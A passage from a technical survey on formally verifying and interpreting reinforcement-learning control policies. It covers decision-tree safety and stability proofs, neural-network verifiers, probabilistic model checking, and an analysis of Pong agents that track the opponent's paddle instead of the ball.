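The safety proof for cart-pole covers the three-node tree that scored perfectly on the version of the task in which the cart must also travel to the right. It shows that if all four state variables start between −0.05 and 0.05, the pole never leans more than a fixed angle from upright.

Bastani and colleagues had to simplify this property in two ways before Z3 could check it. They had no invariant to cover unlimited time, so they limited the proof to the first ten steps. The equations of motion are also nonlinear, so they replaced them with a linear approximation,

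s_{t+1} ≈ A·s_t + B·a_t,

where A and B are fixed tables of coefficients. The approximation is good as long as the pole is nearly upright. With these changes, Z3 proved the property in 1.5 seconds.

The tree's one test has two outcomes, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of pushes in ten steps. For each sequence, the pole's angle at every step is a linear function of the starting state. Z3 had to show that when every push follows the tree's test, none of these sequences takes the pole from an allowed start to too large a lean.

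The proof covers only ten steps, or 5% of a 200-step game. A separate weakness is that it does not bound the error of its linear approximation to the true motion. Bastani and colleagues suggest fixing this by enclosing the true equations between upper and lower bounds, but did not do so. *MoËT* (2019), which distills networks into several small trees and a linear rule that chooses among them, repeated the proof for its own policies with the same ten-step limit and linear approximation.

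The first ten steps can reveal little about the rest of the game, as König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show in *VESPA*. They used VIPER to train 21 new trees on the standard game, with leaf limits ranging from 2 to 128. Their checker starts with the box of all allowed starting states, splits it along the tree's thresholds, and computes for each piece a box guaranteed to contain every possible next state. It repeats this at every step. The boxes may be slightly too large, so the checker can raise false alarms, but a "safe" verdict is a proof for the nonlinear equations.

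Three of the 21 trees averaged at least 490 out of 500 points over 30 games, and the checker proved all three safe for ten steps. It could not prove any of the 21 safe for 200 steps. To rule out false alarms, König and colleagues simulated games from 100 million random starts and found real failures before step 200 for 20 of the trees. One of the high-scoring trees failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts. A test of 1,000 games would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a failure.

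These results show that a policy can pass the ten-step check, score almost perfectly in tests and still drop the pole or let the cart leave the track later. They do not show that the 2018 tree fails, because that was a different tree with a different task. König and colleagues also count leaving the track as a failure, which the earlier property ignored.

VESPA attempts automatic repair, which Bastani and colleagues had suggested as future work. König and colleagues trace each failing box back ten steps, start half of the tree's training games from there, and then run the checker again. They tried this on cart-pole trees trained directly for reward. The average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Repeating the loop with ordinary starts raised it to at least 85.2, so training from near the failures accounts for only part of the gain. The average return fell from 496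 to 423, possibly because the training games ended at step 200 while the scored games ran to 500. The checker proved no tree safe for all 200 steps, in most cases because it ran out of memory.

The method did better on a version of Mountain Car in which the agent chooses how hard to push. In 53 of 60 runs, it ended with a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position in the game. Without the counterexamples, it did so in 46 runs.

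A proof can cover unlimited time for some cart-pole trees. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) tracked the states the system can reach under a five-node tree, which they had pruned after VIPER extracted it. Eventually, every newly reached state already lay inside the set they had covered, so they could conclude that this tree balances the pole forever from the starting states they considered. This closed set serves the same purpose as the invariant in toy Pong.

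Schilling and colleagues prove that whether a tree is safe over unlimited time is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, even if the environment follows very simple rules. Proving a particular tree safe depends on finding a set of states that the system never leaves.

### Cart-pole: a separate proof of stability

Stability is a stricter property than keeping the pole up for 200 steps, because a pole can sway that long without falling. Stability requires the system to settle at the goal over time from any start close enough to it. The goal here is a centered cart and an upright pole, both still, with all four state variables at zero. The region of attraction is the set of starts from which the system settles at the goal.

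Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, V, which works much like the height of a ball in a bowl. V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and it keeps decreasing as the system moves, so the system can stop only at the goal.

A system with a single state variable shows how the calculation goes. Suppose s changes at the rate −s + s³, and take V(s) = s². The rate at which V changes is then

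2s · (−s + s³) = −2s²(1 − s²).

This is negative whenever s lies between −1 and 1 and is not zero, so the state approaches zero from any start in that range. At s = 2, the state moves away from the goal at a rate of 6. V therefore proves stability only within a region, and the proof must establish how large that region is.

For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues built V from squares and products of the four state variables and chose its coefficients to suit the linear approximation of the motion. Then they looked for the largest number ρ such that V decreases in every state where V is at most ρ, using a more accurate polynomial approximation of degree 5. They did this with sum-of-squares optimization, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares. For instance, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², which cannot be negative.

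The policy they first wanted to verify was not stable. They trained a network to keep the pole up, now without moving the cart to the right, and extracted a tree with a perfect score of 200. But the reward only required that the pole not fall below a certain height, so neither the network nor the tree had learned to bring it to rest, and no verification method could have proved either one stable.

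They therefore replaced the expert with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a standard control engineering technique that computes actions from the equations of motion and is stable close to the goal. The new tree again had three nodes, but each leaf held a linear formula for the force instead of a fixed push. It also scored 200. The optimization took 3.9 seconds and verified a region of attraction that includes every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran a method that checks small cells of the state space one at a time, which was, to their knowledge, the only method then available for neural networks. After more than ten minutes, it had covered a region with 10⁻¹⁵ times the volume of the tree's region.

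The tree structure contributes little to this result. Only one leaf applies around the goal, so the proof covers a single linear formula, which imitates an expert that is also linear within 0.05 of the goal. The tree's one test matters only because it sets the leaf's border. Bastani and colleagues take the linear formula's region of attraction and keep the part inside the leaf. Strictly, this is not enough, because a state can cross the border while V is still falling, and the other leaf's formula then applies. The argument is complete only for a region that lies entirely inside the leaf and that a state cannot leave while V is falling.

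### Atari Pong: robustness at five states

Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree wins or even that it returns a particular ball. They chose to verify robustness mainly because it can be checked without such equations. A policy is ε-robust at a state s₀ if it picks the same action in every state that differs from s₀ by at most ε in each input. The largest such ε is the distance to the nearest state with a different action.

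A tree with two inputs is enough to show the calculation:

```
if x <= 0.5:
    go left
else:
    if y <= 0.2:
        stay
    else:
        go right
```

At the point (0.3, 0.6) the tree goes left. Two leaves have a different action, and the distance to each is the larger of the two coordinate changes needed to reach it.

| Leaf | Condition | Change in x | Change in y | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
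| Stay | x > 0.5 and y ≤ 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Go right | x > 0.5 and y > 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The nearest different action is 0.2 away, so the policy is robust at this point for changes of up to 0.2. For a leaf of any tree, Bastani and colleagues compute the distance with a linear program:

minimize ε over all states s, subject to

- s passes every test on the path to the leaf, and
- |s_i − (s₀)_i| ≤ ε for every input i.

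They solve this for each leaf whose action differs from the one at s₀, and the smallest answer is the robustness. (The paper prints "max" in the program, but its text describes the distance to the closest point, which is a minimum.)

An axis-aligned tree doesn't need a linear program because each leaf is a box, so the distance to it can be calculated one input at a time, as in the table. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*. The work for a single tree grows in proportion to its number of nodes. For a neural network with ReLU units, the most common kind, the same problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all cases in time that grows moderately with the network's size.

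The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. With two cases per unit, a network of 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for such networks and tested it on networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft system. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily allows a unit's input and output to violate the ReLU rule, corrects these violations as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

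Bastani and colleagues measured the robustness of the 769-node tree with the perfect score at five random states of Atari Pong. The robustness distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each measurement took just under 2.9 seconds. They also ran Reluplex on a neural network at the same five states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

The comparison dates from 2018, and network verifiers have become much faster since. The difference in times is also weaker evidence for the tree than it appears, because neither policy was derived from the other. The tree's expert plays from the screen image, so Bastani and colleagues trained a separate network on the tree's symbolic inputs. On the other hand, Reluplex only had to find each distance to within 0.1, while the method for trees found it to within 0.00001.

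A robustness of 0.5 is hard to interpret. The definition allows every input to change by the same amount, but the inputs include the ball's position and the paddle's acceleration and jerk, and half a unit may be a large change in one and a small change in another. Robustness also doesn't measure how well a policy plays. A policy that never moves the paddle is perfectly robust in every state but loses every game. A good policy has to change its action somewhere, for example where the ball passes from one side of the paddle to the other, and its robustness is necessarily small near that point.

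### The network, the equations and the screen

The guarantees above apply only to the trees, not to the neural networks they came from. In toy Pong, the network did not have the fault that Z3 found in the tree, so the fault arose when VIPER replaced the network with a smaller policy. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network had other faults. Anyone who uses the network instead of the repaired tree therefore has no proof about its behavior, though also no known failure.

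A proof about the tree may not hold for the network even when the two policies almost always choose the same action. In the *MoËT* experiments, VIPER's best cart-pole tree earned the full 200 points and matched its network's action 97% of the time. At that rate, the two would differ on about six steps in a 200-step game, and any of those differences can take the network to states that the tree would never reach. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network controller into a tree that computes the same function, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network.

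Bastani and colleagues argue that requiring equations for the environment is reasonable because equations of motion exist for most real robots, including sophisticated walking ones. A reviewer of their paper objected that a full model is typically unavailable in real-world settings. Atari Pong supports the objection, since the lack of equations prevented a proof of correct play even for this simple video game. The proof for toy Pong does not carry over, because toy Pong has no opponent and different rules for how the ball moves.

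Even with accurate equations, a proof that covers only separate points in time can miss what happens between them. Schilling and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that has to stay inside a corridor. It can be inside at every point checked and still briefly leave the corridor in between. Their method also covers the motion between those points.

The Atari result also takes positions and velocities as given, though other software has to extract them from the screen image. Bastani and colleagues accept this limit because most verification tasks need a model in terms of such quantities anyway. At a state where the tree is robust to changes of 0.5, an error of up to 0.5 in every extracted number doesn't change the action. But they measured robustness at only five states, and the error can be much larger than 0.5 if the software loses track of the ball.

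## Policy size and the cost of verification

VIPER's trees were simpler than the networks they imitated and also faster to check, which suggests that readable policies are easier to verify. The 2018 timings are weak evidence for this because the trees and networks were checked with different programs, an objection Kohler and colleagues raise in their 2025 evaluation. They tested the link in another way, which first required a measure of readability that doesn't depend on human readers.

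### Time per decision and size in bytes

Kohler and colleagues use one measure for each of Lipton's two senses of simulatability. They use the time a program takes to choose an action to represent the work of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes to represent the work of reading all of it. Their roughly 40,000 distilled policies cover 16 environments and are of 15 kinds: a linear rule, five sizes each of axis-aligned and oblique trees (4 to 128 nodes), and four sizes of neural network (2×2 to 16×16).

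Timing these policies in their usual form gives misleading results. Normally a program loads a policy from a file and calls a library function on the current state. The call looks the same for every policy, and the library does the arithmetic in optimized array operations. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python, with every multiplication and test written out, and run these steps one after another on the same type of processor. The Mountain Car policy, for example, becomes the three formulas printed earlier, plus a few comparisons to find the highest score. Without unfolding, policies of the same class got nearly the same results even when their parameter counts differed greatly. That would contradict user studies in which people found trees of some sizes easier to understand than others.

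After unfolding, trees run faster than networks, but a network can be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Trees are faster because each decision follows only one path, while a network uses all its weights. For the lunar lander, which has eight inputs and four actions, a network with two layers of 16 units needs 448 multiplications per decision, while a balanced tree with 128 leaves needs seven tests. The tree loses this advantage when someone has to read the whole policy, because they must read every path.

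The byte count favors short networks, even though a reader may learn nothing from a page of unlabeled sums. It also depends on formatting, since Python indents each nested test by another four spaces. Ringer and Tokic count leaves instead, because the number of leaves doesn't depend on how the tree is written down. Kohler and colleagues checked that their measures agree with general findings from user studies, but they did not ask anyone to read these policies.

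### The verification test

Each query in the test specifies a region of states and a set of actions, and asks whether the policy picks one of those actions anywhere in the region. In the lunar-lander query mentioned earlier, the region contains all states below some height h, and the action is to push toward the ground. If z_a(s) is the network's score for action a in state s, the solver looks for a state with

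height ≤ h, and z_push(s) ≥ z_a(s) for every other action a.

The query is satisfiable if such a state exists, and unsatisfiable if the policy never pushes down in that region.

A made-up network with two ReLU units shows where the work comes from. Let y be the height and v the downward speed, and let the units be

h₁ = max(0, y − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, v − 0.2).

Suppose the score for pushing down exceeds the best other score by d = h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1. If the query covers heights up to 0.3, h₁ is always zero and h₂ is never negative, so d is at most −0.1 and the query is unsatisfiable. If it covers heights up to 0.8, h₁ can be zero or positive, and the solver has to check each case separately. For heights up to 0.5, h₁ is zero and d is again at most −0.1. Above 0.5, d = y − 0.6 − 2h₂, which is 0.1 at y = 0.7 and v = 0, so this state is a counterexample.

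Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with two layers of two units has at most 16 cases, while one with two layers of 16 units has up to 4.3 billion.

Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries for each environment and reported times only for the unsatisfiable ones, since an "unsatisfiable" result rules out a danger. Verification time fell exponentially as the networks became simpler, on both of their measures of simplicity. They timed only ReLU networks, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable. The experiment therefore shows that size affects verification time among small ReLU networks, but not whether trees are easier to verify than networks.

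The choice of queries also limits the result. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that designing queries to cover all the risks is an open problem. A random region may contain only states that never occur. The unsatisfiable queries can also differ between networks. If a tiny network never chooses a certain action, every query about that action is unsatisfiable and probably quick to settle, which could make small networks look easier to verify than they are on the queries that matter.

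### What complexity theory proves

Kohler and colleagues present their result as confirmation of a claim they attribute to Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, that the cost of verifying a network grows exponentially with its number of parameters. The theorems are different. Barceló and colleagues sort questions about a model into complexity classes, which describe how hard a problem is in the worst case:

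| Question about a model | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs settle the output, whatever the others are? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can some set of at most k inputs settle the output? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

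"Polynomial" means that some algorithm always finishes in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for the other classes, and most researchers believe none exists.

The second question is closest to verification. For a tree, a program can answer it in one pass by discarding the branches that contradict the given inputs and checking whether all the remaining leaves agree. For a network, the question is hard because ReLU units can compute logical operations. When inputs are 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x" and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂". A network can therefore represent any logical formula. A method that answered the question quickly for all networks would also quickly solve a standard hard problem, determining whether a given logical formula is always true.

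Trees are provably easier to verify than networks, but in a narrower sense than the claim about exponential growth in computation suggests. The theorems cover models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and a network trained to land a spacecraft may be much easier to check than the hardest network of its size. The table also gives no overall ranking of trees and linear models, since each is easier on one question. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) reports that, for both trees and networks, finding a smallest set of decisive inputs is easier when the set has to hold for the whole model than when it explains a single decision.

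The results also express the computation needed for verification relative to each model's own size, and a tree can need far more parts than a network for the same task. For example, suppose a policy must determine whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are on. Every path in a tree has to test all 20 inputs, so the tree has 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million, while a network can do the task with 20 hidden units. Checking the tree leaf by leaf then takes about as many steps as trying every on-off combination of those units. Few control tasks require such a large tree relative to the network, but choosing a tree doesn't guarantee that a policy will be quick to verify.

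### Small policies that still perform

In Kohler and colleagues' comparison, no class of policy gave the best balance of performance and readability in every environment. A tree did best on Pong, while a small neural network did best on the lunar lander. Some fairly simple policies solved half-cheetah. On Seaquest, whose object-centric state has 180 numbers, no distilled policy reached the 2,000 points that counted as solving the game. The largest trees had only 128 nodes, so a larger program might solve it and still be readable. Kohler and colleagues also fitted a model to predict how readable an environment's good policies will be. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the importance in predicting time per decision and 36% in predicting size, though these figures are rough because there were only 16 environments.

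A larger tree can land the spacecraft. Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves, and their lander tree averaged 233 points, where 200 counts as solved, compared with 149 for the network it imitated. For simulated robots, even that many leaves were too few to match the network. The half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 points against the network's 8,898, and a tree for a two-legged walker scored 1,815 against 3,917.

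They then tried three ways of pruning such trees. One cuts off everything below a certain depth, and another replaces a subtree with a single leaf when nearly all its training states have the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, counts how often the policy visits each node during play and removes the least visited ones. After each cut, it runs the policy again and undoes the cut if the reward has dropped too far. For example, with a tolerance of 5% and a floor of 80%, a tree that starts at 200 points may lose about 10 points per cut but never fall below 160. After every cut, a cleanup step merges neighboring leaves that have the same action.

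Reward fell unevenly as the trees shrank. In a version of the lander with continuous engine power, the tree's reward dropped from 237 points to 138 at 116 leaves, recovered to 206 at 32 leaves, then fell to 168 at 31. The spread at each size was between about 90 and 165 points, so some of these swings may be due to chance. Smaller trees are still worth testing after a dip, because reward may recover with further pruning.

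Ringer and Tokic measured leaves and reward but not verification times. Going from 1,024 leaves to 32 should make checking a single decision about 32 times faster, but such checks are already fast. The reduction matters more for proofs over many steps, because over ten steps the number of possible sequences of leaves falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰.

Pruning by visits can also be unsafe, because a rarely visited node may be the one that handles an emergency. Ringer and Tokic check the reward because they recognize that some rarely visited nodes are crucial. But an average over test games can easily miss rare failures, such as those of the cart-pole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million starts. The cleanup step leaves every action unchanged, so an earlier proof still holds. Any other cut can change the policy, which then needs a new proof.

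### Verifying the network itself

The alternative is to verify the network directly instead of a tree. This avoids the performance lost in distillation, and the proof applies to the policy in use. It was barely practical when Bastani and colleagues published VIPER, but the tools have improved greatly since.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the current state of the field in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One of the benchmarks is ACAS Xu, the aircraft system on which Reluplex was tried. It has 45 networks of 300 units each and 186 queries. The queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per query. The best tools calculate bounds on every unit's output across the whole region, as in the two-unit example, and split the problem into cases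 only where the bounds are too loose. They do this for many cases at once on graphics processors.

Two other benchmarks concern control over time, which is closer to what the tree proofs attempted. In one, a network called a safety certificate marks out a set of states. The tools have to prove that these states are all safe and that the system never leaves the set, much like the invariant in toy Pong. Three tools solved all 12 queries and found that the certificate fails in six. In the other benchmark, the tools use a Lyapunov function, itself a network, to check whether a neural controller brings a quadrotor to rest. Two tools solved all 80 queries, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. As in the cart-pole proof, the equations of motion are an approximation, here a small network trained to imitate the quadrotor's movements.

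Larger networks are still difficult to verify. On a set of deliberately hard image-recognition queries, the best tool solved 63%. The verifiers can also be wrong. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect answers. An AI model wrote its code from plain-language instructions. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require a checkable proof with every "safe" verdict.

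Verification speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer a tree when checking a single decision by a small control policy. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compare verifiers on networks for tasks including cart-pole and the lunar lander, and find that methods based on bounds handle large numbers of queries best. They call single-decision checks the most mature part of the field. Proofs over many steps are much harder because small errors can add up and make a policy unsafe even if it passes every local check. They name scale as the main obstacle to these proofs and note that no standard benchmarks exist. Verifying policies with memory, teams of agents and transformers (the networks behind language models) remains an open problem.

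A tree keeps a clear advantage over a network when someone wants to find every state in which a policy acts unsafely, not just learn whether one exists. For an axis-aligned tree, these states are the boxes whose leaves hold the unsafe action. For a network, finding them is at least as hard as the counting question in the table. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds on one aircraft collision-avoidance task. An approximate method took 12.8 seconds but found only 91% of the unsafe region, and on cart-pole it found about 76%.

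### Model checking the states a policy can reach

The methods above analyze the formula inside a policy. Model checking only needs the policy to return an action for a given state, so it works in the same way for a tree, a network or a program. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe a tool that builds a map of everything that can happen under one policy:

1. Start from the initial state and ask the policy for its action.
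2. Look up every state to which that action can lead, with its probability, in a model of the environment.
3. Do the same for each new state until no new ones appear.

The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. A program called Storm then calculates the exact probability of an event. The probability p(s) of eventually reaching the goal from state s is the average of p over the possible next states, weighted by the probability of moving to each. Suppose the agent reaches the goal, falls into a hole or stays where it is, each with probability 1/3. Then p = 1/3 + p/3, so p = 1/2. A larger chain has one such equation for each state.

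Gross and colleagues used this method on a neural network trained for Frozen Lake, where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The chain had 14 states, and the agent fell into the water with a probability of 0.18. They needed neither test games nor a readable policy to calculate this probability.

Fixing the policy can shrink the problem because the chain leaves out every state the policy never reaches. In a taxi game, the full model had 8,576 states and the chain had 252. In a game where the agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10 by 10 grid, the chain kept nearly all of the roughly one million states but only a quarter of the 119 million transitions. The full model exceeded the memory of Gross and colleagues' laptop. The chain fit, taking 52 minutes to build and almost four more to check, but the check failed on a 12 by 12 grid.

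The number of reachable states and transitions limits this method, so a smaller policy helps only if it also visits fewer states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the method to policies that choose actions at random. It states that the method can handle networks of any size, but that the policy must have no memory and the states and actions must be discrete. Cart-pole does not qualify because its states are continuous. Rounding each of its four inputs to one of 100 values would give 100 million possible states, far more than the 1.8 million in the largest chain that Gross and colleagues checked.

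The method also needs a complete model with all the probabilities. COOL-MC lets users train a policy in one version of an environment and verify it in another, but does not check that the two match. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to intensive care decisions, where the results can be exact for the model but wrong for patients the model describes badly.

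Exact probabilities also make it possible to study a network's inputs without replacing the network. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, cut all connections from one input and verify the network again. In the obstacle game, cutting the input x lowered the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. In a stock-trading game, cutting the selling price left the probability of avoiding bankruptcy at 1. The policy therefore doesn't need the selling price to avoid bankruptcy, though it may still use it to earn more.

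In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) also look inside the network. They collect the states that matter for a verified property, record which neurons tend to be active together in those states, and rank the neurons by how strongly they connect to other important ones. For a taxi that has to complete two jobs, the highest-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. Cutting both inputs lowered the probability of completing two jobs from 1 to 0.25, the same as if the taxi picked one of the four possible destinations at random.

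## Pong: an agent that followed its opponent instead of the ball

Verification can only check properties that someone has thought to specify, but interpretable policies are also supposed to reveal faults that nobody suspected. While inspecting a decision tree for Atari Pong, Delfosse and colleagues noticed that the agent was following its opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball.

### From the screen to a tree

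The agents of Delfosse and colleagues are called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck agents. A concept bottleneck model first turns its raw input into a list of properties that people have names for, then computes its answer from that list alone. Earlier models of this kind mostly classified images and described each object separately, for example by its color. Delfosse and colleagues added relations between objects, because a player needs to know where the ball is relative to the paddle. A SCoBot works in three stages:

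1. An object extractor turns the latest screen images into a list of objects. Each entry gives the object's type, current and previous position, size, color and orientation.
2. A set of fixed formulas turns this list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. A person chooses the formulas, and this stage involves no learning.
3. An action selector picks an action from the resulting numbers.

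Delfosse and colleagues build the action selector by training a small network with two layers of 64 units by reinforcement learning, then distilling it into a decision tree with VIPER. Without the relations, the trees got worse on six of nine Atari games, while the networks got clearly worse on only one. A network can compute the difference between two positions from the positions alone, but an axis-aligned tree cannot.

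In Pong, where a perfect score is 21 and random play scores −20.7, SCoBots averaged 17.2. Deep agents, which are networks trained on the screen image, averaged about the same, at 16.4, and neither score gave any sign of a problem.

### What the tree showed

Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's path for a single moment of a game. The decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, which made little sense as a way to catch a ball. They then examined the opponent's movement and found that it follows the ball's height with a small delay.

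To measure how closely it does so, they let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%. A rough calculation shows how useful this is to a player. If the ball's height is spread evenly over about 156 pixels, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels. Estimating the ball's height from the opponent's then gives a typical error of

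45 · √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels.

The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that estimates the ball's height this way can still return most shots. But the figure comes from random play. A skilled agent wins points with shots the opponent is too slow to reach, so the opponent's height probably matches the ball's less closely in its games.

Suppose vertical positions are measured down from the top of the screen, with the ball at 100, the opponent at 102 and the agent's paddle at 140. An agent that follows the ball and an agent that follows the opponent would both move up and earn the same reward, so training does not favor following the ball. If the opponent stayed at 170 while the ball was at 100, the agent following the ball would still move up, but the agent following the opponent would move down and miss.

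Following one path through the tree was enough to raise the suspicion that the agent followed its opponent instead of the ball, so nobody had to understand the whole tree. The path did not show how often the tree ignores the ball, or whether agents without a tree also ignore it.

### Hiding the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues tested their trained agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent is invisible but still plays. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. The deep agents could no longer return the ball, even though it was still visible.

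The tree came from a different network with different inputs, so reading it could only suggest that the deep agents might also depend on the opponent. The altered game was needed to show that they do. Unlike in CoinRun, the researchers did the reading before the test and used it to decide what to alter. Testing alone could also have found the Pong fault, since the game has only three moving objects and someone could have hidden each in turn, but the agents were winning and apparently nobody had thought to try.

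Importance maps, a kind of saliency map, had not revealed the problem. For the deep agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like what a good player would watch. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but they look the same whether an agent watches the opponent to aim past it or to guess where the ball is. A test in a decision tree shows which two quantities the policy compares and which action follows, and seeing that comparison made the policy look odd.

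The network might fail in this experiment only because removing an object from the screen produces images that it never saw in training. This objection is even stronger for SCoBots, because the framework enters zeros for any object missing from its list (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*). If the hidden opponent counts as missing, the distance between the paddles becomes meaningless, and any tree that tests this distance could fail even if it mostly follows the ball.

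### An opponent that stops moving

A second altered game, LazyEnemy, avoids this problem by keeping the opponent on the screen. As Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the program reads the ball's horizontal speed from one cell of the console's memory. When the ball is moving toward the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the ball comes back. Every object is visible and in a place where it could normally be. The only change is that the opponent's height no longer follows the ball's when the agent needs to catch the ball.

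Their paper introduces HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games that includes this one. An agent trained with a deep Q-network (DQN) fell from 19 points to −15, and one trained with PPO, a common method that adjusts action probabilities directly, fell from 18 to −15. Random play scores −20.6, so the DQN agent lost about 86% of its lead over random play. An agent trained with a third method, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, and the uncertainty ranges of those two scores overlap. Dependence on the opponent is therefore common but not universal among networks that play from pixels.

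A drop in score could also mean that the altered game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore use mostly simplifications, meaning changes after which people do at least as well as before. LazyEnemy should be easier because the opponent has less time to reach each returned ball, but the evidence from human players is weak for this game. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, they scored −15.2 on the original and −12.2 on LazyEnemy, with wide and overlapping ranges. The people and the DQN agent lost the altered game by similar margins, but only the agent had been winning easily before the change.

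Better evidence comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025), which compares six kinds of PPO agent trained on normal Pong. One saw the ordinary gray image, and one received a list of object positions and other properties. The other four saw images from which a program had removed everything except the objects.

| What the agent receives | Original | Opponent stops | Opponent hidden |
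|---|---|---|---|
| Gray screen image | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects as drawn, background removed | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Objects as plain white boxes | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate image for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

All four agents with masked images kept winning every point when the opponent disappeared, so losing sight of an object is not enough to make a network fail. This weakens the objection to the first experiment but does not rule it out for networks that see the full screen. The same paper cites earlier work in which deep agents trained on each altered version did as well there as on the original. The altered games are therefore not too hard for such networks, and the ones trained on normal Pong had learned something that works only in that version.

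The last row is a problem for readable policies, because a tree needs a list of objects with their properties, and the network that received such a list lost every point once the opponent stopped moving. Blüml and colleagues suggest that image networks are better at using objects that are close together, as the ball and paddle are when the ball bounces. In a list, the opponent's vertical position is as easy to use as the ball's. This explanation is incomplete, since the network given the ordinary gray image also processes nearby pixels together and still dropped to −4.4.

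LazyEnemy scores are also unstable. Agents that saw the objects as drawn scored 20 in the masking study but 12 in the HackAtari study. The test conditions differed, since the HackAtari tests repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time and the masking tests never did. For agents that saw the objects as plain white boxes, the uncertainty range in the masking study was −2 to 20.

These scores don't directly show where a failing agent moves its paddle, but recording the paddle's height during these games would. If the paddle lines up with the stationary opponent, the agent is following the opponent, as the tree suggested. If it moves erratically, the agent may be failing only because the combination of positions is unusual.

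### Whether this is misalignment

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong fault goal misalignment. They compare it to CoinRun because the positions of the ball and the opponent were correlated in training, as were those of the coin and the end of the level.

The comparison is weaker afterward, because the CoinRun agent keeps its skills and still reaches the end of the level, while the Pong agent starts losing. The Pong agent's goal may have been to stay level with the opponent, and it may still pursue that goal competently, but showing this would require the measurement of paddle positions described above. It is at least as natural to say that the agent was always trying to return the ball and used a poor method of locating it.

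In normal Pong the opponent is always visible and always follows the ball, so following the opponent doesn't hurt the agent's performance. This shortcut becomes a fault only if someone wants the policy to work against other opponents, or wants assurance that it acts for sensible reasons. In the HackAtari study, Blüml and colleagues use the second standard, defining misalignment as a failure to learn to select actions for the right reasons. By that standard the Pong agent is misaligned even when it wins, but so is any policy that uses a reliable indirect cue, and many of those are harmless.

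"Shortcut" is the more precise word for what the experiments found. Many agents depend on the opponent's position, which makes them fail when the opponent behaves differently, but the experiments do not establish that the agents have a goal other than winning points. This failure is enough to justify looking for a repair if someone is considering using a policy outside its training conditions.

### Four repairs

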